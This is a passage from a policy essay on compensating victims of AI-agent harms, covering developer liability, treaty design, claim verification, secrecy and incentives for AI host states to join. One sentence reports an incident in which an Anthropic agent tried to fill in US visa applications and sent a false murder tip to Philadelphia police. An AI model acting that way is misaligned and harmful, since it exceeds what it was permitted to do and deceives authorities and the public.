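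Kahn (2026) raises two related problems in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*. Strict liability could discourage companies from publishing open models, and it could push developers to take over their customers' business rather than be liable for what customers do. The second problem is easier to fix, by letting developers recover damages from careless customers. But holding developers liable for copies of open models they cannot control will discourage some harmless releases along with the dangerous ones.

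Developers might also relocate to a state that has not joined the treaty. The EU directive makes importers liable as well as foreign manufacturers, and the model bill applies wherever the developer offers its model. Treaty members could similarly bar developers from selling to their citizens without proof of insurance. This would work less well against a developer that gives its weights away, or whose agents damage a country where it sells nothing.

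Some claims will be false or inflated. A government could blame an agent for an outage that its own neglected equipment had caused, or provoke an attack on itself. Independent investigators should check each claim, and a claimant that caused its own loss should recover nothing for it. The fund and the AI host state would also have a reason to contest weak claims, because their own money would be at stake. For the twenty countries with the smallest losses, the greater danger is probably that a genuine claim will fail because they cannot afford experts to prove it. The fund should pay for those experts.

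Secrecy is a more difficult objection, since developers have trade secrets and governments may use the same models for defence. The EU directive lets courts protect trade secrets while they examine the evidence. An international commission could do the same by letting a few cleared experts inspect the logs. If a state still refused, the commission could presume that the developer's model caused the loss, and the state would have to pay compensation. Kierans and colleagues argue that better records can also help careful developers by reducing uncertainty about what they are liable for.

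### Why an AI host state might agree

By joining, an AI host state would give up a strong position, since nobody can easily sue it now. The most direct incentive to join is access to markets. In the third design, the state's final cost is $10 billion, so at a 1 in 50 annual chance of an accident its expected cost is $200 million a year. Joining is cheaper if the thirty countries would otherwise exclude its developers and the exclusion would cost its economy more than that. This incentive works only if enough countries act together, because a small market acting alone would lose useful services and have little influence.

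A limit on the state's guarantee would also make its costs more predictable, as liability caps did for the nuclear industry. However, if victims can still claim for a failure of due diligence, the limit protects the state only when it has been careful. This condition is sensible because it gives the government a reason to regulate well.

AI host states can be victims too. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in US visa applications and had sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Kahn reports that the White House then ordered leading developers to disclose such incidents at once and help repair the damage. Asking for the same help for foreign governments would be a modest step. The United States and China also endanger each other, so each would gain something from a rule that bound both.

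Diplomacy has so far focused on prevention. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which does not mention compensation. They want mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and consideration of an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Australia's government cited the Medicare breach as a reason to join, according to *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (The Straits Times).

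The call is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, thinks that some guardrails would serve both American and Chinese interests. He told Politico that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to enikos.gr's *AI*. Such a body could help with compensation even if it never handled a claim, because victims could use its incident reports to show what a developer and its government had known.

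The signatories could also begin without the largest AI host states. They could require any developer that sells in their countries to carry insurance and contribute to a fund, and allow AI host states to add their guarantee later. In the example, the insurance and fund would provide $8 billion of the $20 billion before the United States or China added a guarantee.
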